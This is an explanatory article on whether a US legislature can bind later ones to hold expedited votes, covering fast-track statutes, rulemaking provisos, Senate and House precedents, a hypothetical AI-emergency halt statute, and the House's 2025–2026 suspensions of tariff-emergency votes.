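# Can a legislature bind its successors to hold an expedited vote?

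## What would it mean to bind a later legislature to a vote?

Legislatures sometimes settle in advance how they will decide a question that has not yet come up. A statute may provide that once the president takes a certain step, both chambers will vote on it within a fixed number of days, after limited debate and without amendments. This is an expedited procedure, often called a "fast track". The US Congress has enacted many, including for trade agreements, military base closures, nuclear waste sites and the use of armed force. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research agency, counted 54 sets of these procedures in the House's rule book in *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015).

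The members who enact such a procedure are often not the members who have to use it. After an election, a new majority may not want to hold a vote that seemed sensible when the procedure was enacted. Whether it must hold the vote anyway depends first on what kind of text contains the promise, because that determines who can undo it.

### Statutes, standing rules and special rules

A federal bill becomes a statute when both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Repealing a statute takes the same steps. A joint resolution goes through the same process and has the same legal force. Congress often uses one to approve or reject a single executive decision.

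A standing rule governs how one chamber conducts its business. The Constitution lets each house "determine the rules of its proceedings", so each adopts and changes its standing rules without needing the agreement of the other chamber or the president. The House adopts its rules afresh at the start of every two-year Congress. The Senate's rules carry over, on the theory that the Senate is a continuing body. *Professor Bruhl and Senate Continuity*, a post on the legal blog Point of Order, relays law professor Aaron-Andrew Bruhl's observation that the Senate has written this theory into its Rule V.

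A special rule is narrower: it is a House resolution, normally drafted by the House Rules Committee, that brings a particular measure to the floor and sets the terms of debate. Oleszek (2024) explains in *Special Rules in the House of Representatives* that a simple majority adopts it, usually along party lines, and that it can waive the standing rules for that measure. It can also waive procedural requirements set by statute.

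Expedited procedures combine features of these categories. Congress writes them into statutes but enacts them under each chamber's power over its own rules, and they have the force of standing rules. The House's compilation, *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*, classes them as technically "Rules of the House" and notes that the House customarily readopts them at the start of each Congress. Congress puts them in statutes mainly for convenience, because they are tied to other provisions of the same law that set out what the president or an agency must do.

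### Why most bills never reach a vote

In the House, most bills die in committee. The Speaker refers a new bill to the committee responsible for its subject, and if that committee does nothing, the bill expires at the end of the Congress. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures, but the Congressional Research Service found that this has rarely worked. In September 2026, a petition for a bill on veterans' benefits did receive enough signatures, as Roll Call reported in *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026). Even a bill that a committee has approved usually needs a special rule or a similar device to reach the floor, and the majority party's leaders largely control those.

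Once a bill is on the House floor, a majority can end debate whenever it likes. In the Senate, a senator who has the floor may generally speak for as long as he or she wishes, and no motion allows a simple majority to cut off debate and pass a bill. Using this freedom to prevent a vote is called a filibuster. Most bills are open to at least two filibusters, the first on the motion to take up the bill and the second on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017).

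The Senate can limit further debate through a vote called cloture. Sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. Passing the bill still takes only a simple majority, but a majority with fewer than 60 votes may never reach the vote on passage. Opponents could also make a bill with 60 supporters miss a seven-day deadline, because two full rounds of cloture take about a week even if the Senate sits around the clock.

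The threshold still limits what a Senate majority can pass. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027. That is enough to confirm nominees and pass budget measures, but not to pass most other legislation without Republican help. The party's senators disagree about whether to change the filibuster.

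Formally amending the Senate's standing rules is harder still, since ending debate on an amendment takes two-thirds of those voting. Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* (2019) describes a way around this. A senator claims that a rule means something other than its accepted reading, the presiding officer disagrees, and a simple majority overturns the ruling, which sets a new precedent. The Senate did this in 2013 and 2017 to let a majority end debate on nominations. A simple majority can therefore change how the rules apply without amending them, if it holds together.

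A statute can also limit debate on one class of measure from the outset, so the Senate does not need cloture. Since the 1970s the Senate has built up a series of these limits, which Reynolds (2017) calls "majoritarian exceptions" in *Exceptions to the Rule*. The best known is budget reconciliation, the process for certain tax and spending bills. Expedited procedures for votes on executive decisions limit debate in the same way.

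### The parts of an expedited procedure

The 2008 bank rescue law set up an unusually fast procedure for a later vote in Congress. It allowed the Treasury to hold up to $350 billion of troubled assets, in two stages. To raise that limit, the president had to send Congress a report. The limit then rose to $700 billion unless Congress refused by joint resolution within 15 calendar days. Davis (2008) describes the steps in *“Fast Track” Parliamentary Procedures of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*.

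The first part is a trigger, here the arrival of the president's report, so no committee chair or party leader chooses when the deadlines begin. If Congress had adjourned, the 2008 law directed its leaders to call members back, in the House by the second day after the report arrived. The law also defines the measure that gets the special treatment. The 2008 law dictated the resolution's exact words because members could otherwise attach unrelated proposals to a measure that is hard to stop.

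Next, someone has to introduce the resolution. In 2008 members had until the third day. Other statutes make introduction more certain. For example, an older law on reorganizing the executive branch, whose text the House still prints, required named committee chairs to introduce the resolution, or designate members to do so, by the next day of session.

The committee deadline deals with the largest obstacle in the House. Under the 2008 law, a House committee automatically lost control of the resolution if it had not reported it within five days. In the Senate, the resolution skipped committee. Many statutes have a weaker version that requires the chamber to vote to discharge the committee. Others, such as the War Powers Act of 1973, set a deadline but provide no consequence for missing it. More than a quarter of the sets in the Congressional Research Service's survey let a committee block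 the measure by not acting on it.

A measure that gets out of committee still won't reach a vote if the leadership never schedules it. Expedited procedures therefore make the measure "privileged", meaning it can interrupt the chamber's normal order of business. Typically, any member may move to take it up, and nobody may debate that motion. In the House, this lets members bypass the leadership and the Rules Committee. In the Senate, the ban on debate removes the first of the two filibusters.

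The chamber can still vote down the motion to consider the resolution, and then it never votes on the resolution itself. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* (2003) argues that members still cannot hide their position, because a recorded vote against considering a measure shows where they stand on it. That seems right but incomplete, because a member can explain such a vote as a judgment about timing, which is harder to do with a vote on the merits.

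A limit on debate prevents the second filibuster. The 2008 law allowed two hours of debate in the House and ten in the Senate. The limit matters much less in the House, which can limit its own debate at any time through a special rule.

The ban on amendments stops opponents from using up time with one proposal after another, and it keeps the House and Senate texts identical. If the texts differ, the chambers must negotiate, and no procedure can force them to agree by a given date. A related provision has the second chamber to act vote on the first chamber's copy of the resolution instead of its own. Otherwise, each chamber could pass its own copy, and neither copy would have passed both chambers.

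The last step is the final vote, which the 2008 law required as soon as debate ended. The law also barred motions to postpone the resolution or send it back to committee, either of which would have shelved it without a direct decision. The Trade Act of 1974 also sets a deadline for the vote, the fifteenth day of session after the measure leaves committee.

The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or "Fast-Track" Legislative Procedures* (2015) warns that a procedure lacking any of these parts leaves room for delay. Congress sometimes omits one on purpose because a committee wants to keep its veto.

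### Entrenchment

A procedure can be complete in this sense and still be easy to abolish, because it may not be entrenched. A law or rule is entrenched when it is harder for a later legislature to change than it was to adopt, or impossible to change.

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) illustrate how a statute could bind a later legislature with the example of a ban on bicycles in a park. An ordinary statute would only ban the bicycles. An entrenching statute would also require a two-thirds majority in both chambers to repeal the ban. A later majority that wanted bicycles back would then need more votes than were needed to ban them.

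Posner and Vermeule argue that the drafters can make the clause, R, cover itself, so that repealing either R or the ban, P, takes a two-thirds vote. Otherwise a later majority could repeal R by simple majority and then repeal P. A later majority could also leave the statute in place and defeat its purpose, for example by closing the park and reopening the same land as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule think this does not make entrenchment impossible, because courts and legislatures also have to spot evasion of constitutions and tax laws.

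American law may not give R any effect. The orthodox position is that one legislature may not bind its successors. Under the corresponding last-in-time rule, the later of two conflicting statutes prevails. Posner and Vermeule want to abandon the orthodox position, which most earlier scholars who wrote on the question defended.

An entrenched promise of a vote would have the same two parts. P would be "each chamber shall vote within seven days", and R would be "only a two-thirds majority may change this procedure". Expedited procedures in US statutes normally have no R. Instead, they usually include a rulemaking proviso, in which Congress recognizes that either chamber may change the procedure at any time. These procedures can still constrain later legislatures somewhat. Posner and Vermeule call the base-closing process a "weak form of entrenchment", because a majority could repeal it but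 Congress had made repeal harder by giving the work to an outside body.

### Three different promises

Talk of "binding" a later legislature conflates three promises: that a law will not be repealed, that a vote will take place, and that the vote will go a particular way.

A legislature makes the second promise when it enacts expedited procedures. The Congressional Research Service says these procedures are meant only to help make a vote on a bill possible, not to guarantee that it becomes law. No ordinary procedural statute includes the third promise, since members remain free to vote no.

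In practice, a legislature can also keep one of these promises without keeping another. A chamber might leave the statute in force but set aside its procedure for one resolution, so that the vote does not happen. Or Congress might hold the vote on time and reject the resolution. Supporters may feel cheated, but the legislature has done everything it promised.

### An example statute for an AI emergency

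The same pattern could serve for an emergency involving artificial intelligence. The following statute is hypothetical, and Congress has enacted nothing of the kind:

1. A designated official certifies to Congress that an AI emergency exists. This is day zero.
2. On day one, members introduce in each chamber a joint resolution ordering a temporary halt to the AI training or deployment that the certificate specifies.
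3. Committees have three days to report the resolution. After that they lose control of it automatically, and any member may move to take it up.
4. Nobody may amend the resolution, in committee or on the floor.
5. Debate in each chamber lasts no more than ten hours.
6. Each chamber holds a final vote by the end of day seven.
7. Congress enacts these procedures as an exercise of each chamber's rulemaking power, and recognizes that either chamber may change them at any time, as it may any other rule.

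The schedule is tight but not unreasonable. The committees finish on day four, leaving three days for ten hours of debate. Under the 2008 law, the resolution was ready for the floor of both chambers by day six.

Under the expedited procedure, a party with 56 Senate seats could pass the halt on its own votes, whereas an ordinary bill with the same text would need at least four senators from the other side to end debate. The president would still have to sign the resolution. Opponents of the 2008 type of procedure had long complained that a president and 34 senators could together defeat everyone else, because a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. That danger is greatest when Congress is trying to block something the president wants. It may be smaller here, because an executive official would probably have asked for the halt, but an official's certificate does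 not commit the president to signing.

The example statute also differs from the 2008 law in what happens if Congress does nothing. In 2008, the Treasury could then go ahead. Here, the certificate only starts a clock, and the training or deployment continues if no vote is held. Opponents of the halt can therefore prevent it by blocking the vote on day seven, even if they would have lost that vote.

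## Why can one chamber cancel a vote that a statute promises?

Article I of the US Constitution gives each chamber power over its own procedure by providing that "Each House may determine the Rules of its Proceedings". *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure* (Vermeule, 2003) describes this Rules of Proceedings Clause as in effect a delegation from the framers to later legislators. The framers fixed some procedures themselves, such as the steps for overriding a veto, and left each chamber to choose the rest. A chamber keeps this power after adopting a rule, and the Supreme Court called it "a continuous power" in *United States v. Ballin* (1892).

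Congress puts expedited procedures in statutes, and normally only a new statute can undo an old one. Under that rule, a House majority that wanted to cancel a promised vote would need the Senate's agreement and the president's signature. Congress avoids this by adding a rulemaking proviso to nearly all such statutes.

### The rulemaking proviso

One version is section 908 of title 5 of the US Code, which covered votes on presidents' plans to reorganize the executive branch. The U.S. House's rule book, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* (the House Manual), includes the text. Congress enacts the voting procedures as "an exercise of the rulemaking power" of the two chambers, so that they are "deemed a part of the rules of each House". It does so "with full recognition of the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" on its own procedure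 at any time, as with any other rule.

An expedited procedure set by statute counts as a rule of each chamber, even though both chambers passed it and the president signed it. Ho (2015) explains in *Budgeting on Autopilot* that Congress says so explicitly because readers could otherwise infer that only another statute can change the procedure. That inference would be in tension with the Rules of Proceedings Clause.

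Each chamber has the right to change an expedited procedure because the procedure is a chamber rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, either chamber may waive, suspend, amend or repeal the procedure as it applies to that chamber, without asking the other chamber or the president. By using the word "recognition" in the proviso, Congress acknowledges a right that it believes the Constitution already gives each chamber, so it is doubtful that leaving the proviso out would take the right away.

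In the reorganization law, the proviso covers only sections 909 to 912, which deal with introduction, committees, debate and voting. It does not cover section 906, under which a president's plan took effect only if both chambers approved it by joint resolution within 90 days and the president signed the resolution. A chamber's failure to act counted as disapproval. Neither chamber could change those consequences with a rule of its own. Similarly, under the example statute, the House could cancel its vote on a halt to AI training, but it could not order a halt by itself or take away the official's power to certify an emergency.

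### Cancelling the vote in the House

According to section 1130 of the House Manual, the House keeps its constitutional right to change its rules at any time, so the Rules Committee may report a resolution that varies a procedure set by statute. The House's guide to its own practice is slightly blunter. Its chapter *Congressional Procedures Enacted in Law* states that the committee may report a resolution "varying (or disabling)" such procedures.

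Suppose the official in the example statute certifies an AI emergency on a Monday, and the House majority does not want to vote on a halt. The Rules Committee, where the majority party gives itself about two-thirds of the seats, meets that evening to write a special rule for a farm bill. At the end, it adds a sentence that exempts any resolution based on Monday's certificate from the expedited procedure. The committee could instead leave the procedure in place and stop the count of days so that day seven never arrives, as House leaders did in 2025 to put off votes on tariff emergencies.

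The House ordinarily cannot take up a special rule on the day the committee reports it unless two-thirds of those voting agree, so the rule reaches the floor on Tuesday. Members debate it for up to an hour, then vote once on both the terms for the farm bill and the cancellation. If a simple majority votes yes, the cancellation takes effect immediately, without a Senate vote or the president's signature. The majority has used about one of the seven days the schedule allowed.

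*Hinds' Precedents, Volume 5*, the House's collection of its early rulings, records an objection from 1895 to a resolution that brought up a bill still before another committee. Speaker Charles Crisp overruled the objection, holding that the Rules Committee could propose a change to how a bill was being handled and that the House could decide whether to make it. The House uses the same power when it adopts a special rule that takes a measure off the floor instead of bringing one up.

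The drafters of a special rule have to be explicit if they want to set aside a statutory procedure. The House's practice guide reports a 1981 precedent under which the Speaker keeps applying a resolution's statutory procedure wherever it is consistent with the special rule the House has adopted for that resolution. A special rule that did not mention the AI procedure would leave it in force.

Cancelling the vote through an unrelated special rule also hides members' positions better than a vote against taking up the halt would. A member who votes for a special rule on farm policy can say the vote was about farm policy. Majority members who want the vote on AI can save it only by defeating their own party's special rule, which would also defeat the plan for considering a bill they may support.

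Members also can't easily restore a cancelled vote. In 1887 some members argued that, because the Constitution gives the House power over its rules, any proposal to change those rules must get priority on the floor. Speaker John Carlisle rejected this, holding that the House's power over how it changes its rules was just as absolute as its power over ordinary business, and that the House had chosen to send such proposals to the Rules Committee. The committee that wrote the cancellation would therefore receive any proposal to reverse it. A discharge petition could get around the committee, but it takes more time than a seven-day procedure allows.

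Congress has occasionally written a chamber's power to cancel the vote into the statute itself. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which the first section called the War Powers Act, sets deadlines for committee reports and floor votes on the use of force "unless such House shall otherwise determine by the yeas and nays" (a recorded vote). A majority can still decline to hold the floor vote, but if members follow the statute, each of them has to go on record about the deadline. The House could presumably change the recorded-vote requirement too, because it is also one of the House's rules.

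### Re-adoption at the start of each Congress

Every two years, when the House adopts its rules, a majority gets another opportunity to cancel a promised vote. *House Practice*, the House's practice guide, says that adopting the rules takes a majority vote, and that members can amend the rules resolution only if its manager allows it or the House first votes down the motion to end debate. On January 3, 2025, the House readopted the previous Congress's rules with changes, according to the Congressional Research Service report *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*.

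Each new House readopts the statutory procedures through a single clause. In the House Manual for the 117th Congress, it is the first clause of Rule XXIX, which provides that the "provisions of law" that were House rules at the end of the last Congress shall continue to govern. The current Manual groups those provisions under 39 headings, from executive reorganization to the Ukraine aid law of 2024. Members do not vote on the provisions one by one, and few probably notice the clause.

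A new majority could end any one of these procedures in the House with a sentence in the rules resolution. The statute would stay in the US Code and the Senate's version of the procedure would be unaffected, but no member could invoke the procedure in the House. *Deschler's Precedents*, a later collection of House rulings, supports this reading. It treats each new House's power to make its rules as free from control by the previous House's rules or by a law from an earlier Congress. It cites, among other authorities, Speaker Carl Albert's 1971 remarks about a legislative reorganization act of the previous Congress.

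The House can use the same power to strengthen a statute's promise of a vote. In its 2025 rules resolution, it barred members from tabling a motion to take a War Powers measure away from a committee. Tabling kills a proposal without a direct vote on it. The House adopted this protection alone and only for that Congress, so the next House can drop it by leaving it out of its own rules.

In 1860 the House tried to make its rules carry over to later Houses by adopting a rule that they would govern "the present and succeeding Congresses, unless otherwise ordered". When James Garfield, the future president, relied on this rule in 1875, Speaker Michael Kerr ruled that an earlier House could not take away the present House's constitutional right to adopt its own rules. But in 1879 Speaker Samuel Randall thought the 1860 rule proper, and the House continued under the old rules without voting to adopt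 them.

Speaker Thomas Reed ended the experiment in 1889 and 1890. He wanted to break the obstruction that the old rules protected, so he disregarded the 1860 rule and ran the House under general parliamentary law until it adopted a new code. In that interval he made two famous rulings, one counting members present toward a quorum and the other refusing motions meant only to delay. A minority had relied on rules carried over from one House to the next, and those rules lost their force when a majority stopped accepting the carryover.

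### Cancelling the vote in the Senate

The Senate has no counterpart to the House's special rule. Senators arrange much of their business by unanimous consent, and such an agreement can postpone or drop a promised vote. But a single objection blocks the agreement, so any senator who wants the vote can insist on the statutory timetable.

A Senate majority could instead propose a resolution that changes the procedure. Opponents could filibuster it, and a simple majority could not end the debate by cloture. The filibuster thus helps protect the procedure from repeal, even though the procedure exists to get a measure past the filibuster.

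A simple majority can weaken this protection by overturning the presiding officer's ruling, which sets a new precedent. The Senate did this in 2013 for votes to end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 for Supreme Court nominations. It used the same method in 2019 to cut debate on most lower-level nominees after a cloture vote from 30 hours to two, and in 2025 to allow such nominees to be confirmed in groups. An article in National Review, written before the 2019 change, conceded that the majority leader would be circumventing the text of Rule XXII, the rule on cloture. It argued that this was legitimate because the Senate's real rules include precedents that override the written ones.

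All four of those precedents made it easier for a majority to reach a vote, but a majority could use the same method to avoid one. Under the example statute, a senator might claim that the official's certificate describes an ordinary software failure, so the resolution does not qualify for expedited treatment. If the presiding officer rejected the claim and a majority overturned that ruling, the resolution would lose its protection and face two filibusters, like any other bill.

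Expedited procedures can even make it easier for a chamber to cancel the vote. The reorganization law requires each chamber to decide appeals from the presiding officer's rulings on the procedure without debate. Congress included that clause to stop opponents from using appeals to waste time, but it also prevents supporters of the vote from filibustering an appeal meant to cancel it. If the example statute had the same clause, a hostile majority could cancel the vote quickly.

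Statutory procedures, like the Senate's other rules, carry over from one Congress to the next without a vote. The theory is that the Senate is a continuing body because at most a third of its seats are normally up for election at once. Some senators and scholars reject this theory and hold that each new Senate may adopt its rules by majority vote. They rely partly on court decisions that one legislature cannot bind its successors. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) replies that those decisions all concern statutes, and that no court has suggested, even in passing, that the principle applies to a chamber's internal rules.

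Whether the Senate is a continuing body matters a great deal for the filibuster but less for a promised vote. If it is, the Senate that made the promise in 2026 is formally the same body that breaks it in 2028, and it may still reverse its own decision. Continuity protects the two-thirds threshold for ending debate on a change to the standing rules, but the Senate has used precedent to get around its written rules four times.

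Akhil Amar's chapter *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) offers a comparison from the Supreme Court. By tradition, four of the nine justices can put a case on the docket, and they can ordinarily count on full briefing and oral argument, but five justices can dismiss the case at any time. The minority's right is real, and lawyers organize their work around it, but it lasts only as long as the majority goes along with it. A senator's right to an expedited vote depends on the majority in much the same way.

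### A statute without the proviso

A drafter who wanted a stronger promise might delete clause 7 of the example statute, which contains the proviso. There is little experience with statutes that omit it. Ho reports that *Using Statutes To Set Legislative Rules* (Bruhl 2003), a study of what Bruhl calls "statutized rules", found only a few without the proviso.

The best argument that the deletion would make a difference comes from *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. A statute had let either chamber, by its own resolution, overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable person to stay in the country. The Court held this unconstitutional because it regarded the resolution as a legislative act, which has to pass both chambers in identical form (bicameralism) and go to the president. Bruhl's 2007 article *If the Judicial Confirmation Process Is Broken, Can a Statute Fix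 It?* describes the difficulty this creates. *Chadha* seems to mean that only a statute can undo a statute, so if the House can switch off a statutory voting procedure, it appears to be nullifying part of the US Code by itself.

*Chadha* probably doesn't prevent one chamber from cancelling the vote. The one-chamber veto in that case changed the legal position of someone outside Congress, whereas cancelling a vote changes only what the chamber itself will do next. The Court also acknowledged in a footnote that each chamber may act alone on certain internal matters, citing the Rules of Proceedings Clause. If that clause gives each chamber its own power over procedure, using that power is one of the Constitution's own exceptions to bicameralism.

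Taking the power away would create a separation-of-powers problem. If the statute had no proviso and did bind the House, a House majority that wanted to change its timetable would need the Senate to pass a repeal and the president to sign it. A president who wanted the halt could veto the repeal and, with the support of 34 senators, force the House to follow a procedure that most of its members opposed. That would be hard to reconcile with a clause that lets each House determine its own rules.

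The House agreed to the vote when it passed the statute, but the members who agreed may have left, and under House precedents it matters whether the sitting House passed the law. In January 1877, Congress passed a law for counting the votes in the disputed presidential election of 1876, with limits on when the chambers could adjourn. When a member moved that the House adjourn for longer than the law allowed, Speaker Randall refused to entertain the motion, and he later held that the House could not perform an act forbidden by law. *Hinds' Precedents* points out that this same House had passed the law, so the ruling did not decide whether a Congress can bind a later House. According to *Deschler's Precedents*, a law that the sitting House helped to pass has bound it in matters of procedure, but a law from an earlier Congress cannot limit its power over its rules.

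In 1871, House rules conflicted with a statute. The previous Congress had passed a law giving the delegate from the District of Columbia a seat on the House committee for the District, but House rules fixed that committee at nine members. Speaker James Blaine did not think the law alone allowed him to appoint a tenth, so he asked the House to decide whether to follow the law or the rule. The delegate got the seat only after the House adopted a new rule providing for it.

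Scholars disagree about whether such a statute would count as entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule define an entrenched law as one that binds later legislative action "in the same form". A statute without the proviso would not meet that definition, because Congress could repeal it with an ordinary statute. It would be a hybrid, a statute that restricts a different form of action, the resolution of a single chamber. According to Ho, Bruhl still treats procedural rules enacted in statutes as similar to entrenchment, because both make some later choices harder. Ho adds that the proviso removes even this hybrid effect, since the chamber can still change the procedure by a simple resolution.

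Posner and Vermeule see nothing in the idea of entrenchment itself that requires treating statutes and internal rules differently, but they allow that other constitutional arguments might. Bruhl's 2007 article on a possible statute to speed up votes on judges considers one such argument. After a section headed "The Failure of the Entrenchment Critique", it discusses whether the statute would interfere with the Senate's autonomy. That seems the right question, because the main objection to a binding procedure is that it would give the other chamber and the president a say over rules that the Constitution leaves to one chamber. This would be a problem even if the law were only a week old.

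Bruhl also notes that Congress has regulated its own procedure by statute from the beginning. The first law in the official collection of federal statutes, from 1789, governs the order of business at the start of a new Congress, so it is hard to argue that the Constitution forbids such laws altogether. However, Bruhl observes that legislators have treated procedural rules set by statute as less binding than a normal statute.

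Deleting clause 7 would probably gain the drafters of the example statute very little in the House. Until the next election, members could cite the 1877 rulings against an attempt to cancel the vote, but from the following January precedent would favor the new majority. Even before then, the majority could cite the House Manual, which describes these procedures as House rules whether Congress enacted them "expressly or impliedly" under its rulemaking power. On that view, the Rules Committee could vary the procedure with or without the proviso. Deleting clause 7 might matter more in the Senate, where the rules carry over from one Congress to the next and a majority would have to set a precedent that openly conflicted with a statute.

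Congress keeps enacting these procedures even though a majority can easily get out of them. Ho's explanation is that they work, to the extent they work at all, because members are reluctant to break a rule that already exists. Ho calls this reluctance "legalism", following the political theorist Judith Shklar. Evidence of its strength is mixed. The law review article *Interpreting by the Rules* contends that Congress breaks its own rules "with impunity". But Gould (2020), in *Law Within Congress*, points out that budget rules limited what Republicans could put in their bills to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. A Senate majority could have overridden those limits by setting a precedent, but it did not, even though repeal was one of the party's main goals.

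## How did the House suspend the promised votes on tariff emergencies in 2025 and 2026?

On February 1, 2025, President Trump declared three national emergencies and used them to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which gives presidents broad economic powers once they have declared an emergency. Congress can end such an emergency, and a statute provides for a quick vote on whether to do so. House Republican leaders used special rules to block that vote for almost a year.

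### Two duties in section 202

Section 202 of the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires an expedited vote on a joint resolution to end an emergency. The committee that receives the resolution has 15 calendar days to report it. A floor vote must follow within three days, as Roll Call's *House majority rules* explains. Josh Huder, a Congress scholar at Georgetown University, told Roll Call that members of the minority could use the procedure to put every Republican on the record about the tariffs.

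Section 202 also includes a rulemaking proviso and lets each chamber override the section's deadlines by recorded vote. The War Powers Resolution contains the same recorded-vote exception.

A separate part of section 202 requires each chamber to meet within six months of a declaration, and every six months after that, to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The statute provides no consequence for failing to do so, and Congress largely ignored the duty for four decades. Neither chamber seems to have voted on ending an emergency before 2019, when both voted to end the one Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed that resolution. By March 2025, only one termination had become law, a 2023 measure that ended the Covid-19 emergency.

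In 2025, House leaders disabled the 15-day deadline, the part of section 202 that individual members could use. In doing so, they were not abandoning a habit of regular reviews.

### Days that did not count

In March 2025, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had resolutions pending to end the Canada and Mexico emergencies, and he could have brought both to the floor once the House returned from a recess later that month. On March 11, the House took up H.Res. 211, a special rule for three measures, including a bill to keep the government open. Its last section provided that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day for purposes of section 202" for resolutions ending the February 1 emergencies. The full text is in the Congressional Record under *Providing for Consideration of H.J. Res. 25* (2025).

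This wording works because the committee's deadline is a count of calendar days. If a resolution is on its eighth day when the House adopts the rule, it stays on its eighth day. The committee never misses its deadline, so the resolution never gains the right to a floor vote. Supporters can then get a vote only through a discharge petition or a special rule of their own.

The House adopted H.Res. 211 by 216 votes to 214, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, complained that Republicans had "slipped in a little clause" after everyone had gone home. A Republican who wanted the tariff vote would have had to vote against the rule for the funding bill, with a government shutdown days away.

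On April 8, a member proposed an amendment to make the days count again. Legilist's *HRES 304* (2025) records that the proposal went to the Rules Committee, which had written the suspension. The next day the House adopted H.Res. 313, a special rule for the annual budget resolution. The rule also stopped the count for the April 2 emergency, which Trump had declared over trade deficits and used to impose tariffs on imports from around the world. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to H. Con. Res. 14* (2025), Virginia Foxx, the Republican who managed the rule, described this as a provision that "tolls the day count", using the legal term for pausing a deadline.

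Both suspensions would have ended by the end of 2025. In September, Republican leaders put an extension to March 31, 2026 into H.Res. 707, a rule for bills on crime in Washington, D.C. and on energy. They also added the emergency that Trump had declared on July 30 over Brazil, using more direct wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 707* (2025) provides that section 202 "shall not apply" to a resolution ending that emergency.

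Six Republicans first voted against the rule, H.Res. 707, which was enough to defeat it. Leaders had allotted five minutes for the vote but kept it open for 46 while they negotiated on the floor, Deseret News (2025) reported. Don Bacon, Tom McClintock and Jay Obernolte then switched, and the rule passed by 213 votes to 211. Thomas Massie, Kevin Kiley and Victoria Spartz still opposed it. According to Roll Call, Speaker Mike Johnson had promised the three who switched that the suspension would end on January 31 instead of March 31.

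Johnson kept that pledge the next day through H.Res. 722, a rule for another funding bill. In the debate (Congressional Record, 2025), McGovern mocked the concession and said the holdouts had also reportedly obtained a working group on trade, although the House already had a trade subcommittee. But the earlier end date proved important.

| Resolution | Date | Result | Emergencies covered, by date declared | Period in which the deadlines did not run |
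|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.Res. 211 | March 11, 2025 | Adopted, 216–214 | February 1, 2025 (Canada, Mexico, China) | March 11, 2025 to the end of the session |
| H.Res. 313 | April 9, 2025 | Adopted | April 2, 2025 (trade deficits) | April 9 to September 30, 2025 |
| H.Res. 707 | September 16, 2025 | Adopted, 213–211 | The above, plus July 30, 2025 (Brazil) | Extended to March 31, 2026 |
| H.Res. 722 | September 17, 2025 | Adopted | Same as H.Res. 707 | Shortened to January 31, 2026 |
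| H.Res. 1042 | February 10, 2026 | Rejected, 214–217 | The above, plus August 6, 2025 | Would have been February 10 to July 31, 2026 |

The resolutions show that the House adopted H.Res. 707 on September 16, 2025, and that H.Res. 722 set the new end date at January 31, 2026. Some later accounts give different dates. In a February 2026 floor speech, Kiley placed the September vote in November and gave the end date as January 30. A Roll Call report gave the end date as December 31, 2025.

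### The rule that failed

After the suspension expired, the resolutions on Canada and Mexico became due for a vote in the second week of February. Republican leaders tried to stop the count of days again through H.Res. 1042, a rule for bills on tasers, undersea cables and critical minerals. Its fourth section would have excluded every day through July 31 from the count for four emergencies. By then, two Republican votes against the rule were enough to defeat it if every Democrat also voted no.

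The leaders postponed the vote from early afternoon until 8:30 that evening while they tried to persuade the doubters. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* reports that Johnson apparently persuaded Spartz, who had earlier wanted to stop waiting for the Supreme Court. McClintock also voted yes, arguing that changing the status quo before the Court had ruled would be unwise. Leaders again held a five-minute vote open, this time for roughly 50 minutes. The rule failed by 214 votes to 217, as the roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) shows, with Bacon, Kiley and Massie joining all 214 Democrats in voting no.

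Massie and Bacon both relied on Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. Bacon also thought the tariffs were bad policy and called them "a big tax" on American consumers.

Kiley objected mainly to the procedure, and that objection bears more directly on promised votes. In the Congressional Record, Kiley explains that members normally vote for their party's special rules because the House cannot function otherwise. Kiley had always done so except when leaders used a rule to change policy. Kiley argued that this rule would "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day" and surrender members' power to their leaders and the president. Kiley had also understood the January date to be final and was surprised when leaders tried to extend the suspension to July.

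The three defectors had a chance to remove the tariff section without defeating the rule. Joe Neguse, who managed the debate for the Democrats, wanted to offer an amendment striking that section, but he could do so only if the House first refused to end debate. Bacon, Kiley and Massie voted with their party to end debate, a motion that passed 216 to 214, and then helped defeat the whole rule.

This delayed their party's other bills by about a day. The Rules Committee approved a new rule that night without the tariff language, and the House passed the minerals bill the following evening. When leaders attach a suspension to other business, they make the suspension harder to oppose, but in this case opposing it did little harm because they could quickly bring the other bills back.

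### The vote on Canada

Minutes after the rule failed, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for unanimous consent to bring up Meeks's Canada resolution, H.J.Res. 72, and nobody objected. The House debated it for an hour on February 11, a year and ten days after Trump declared the emergency.

The emergency concerned illegal drugs crossing the northern border. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), it had brought a 25% tariff on most Canadian goods, which Trump later raised to 35% for goods outside the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record, Mast argued that the vote was about fentanyl, not tariffs, and that pressure from the tariffs had made Canada act against drug laboratories. Meeks replied that Canada was an ally and no threat, and that the tariffs had cost American families nearly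 $1,700 in a year.

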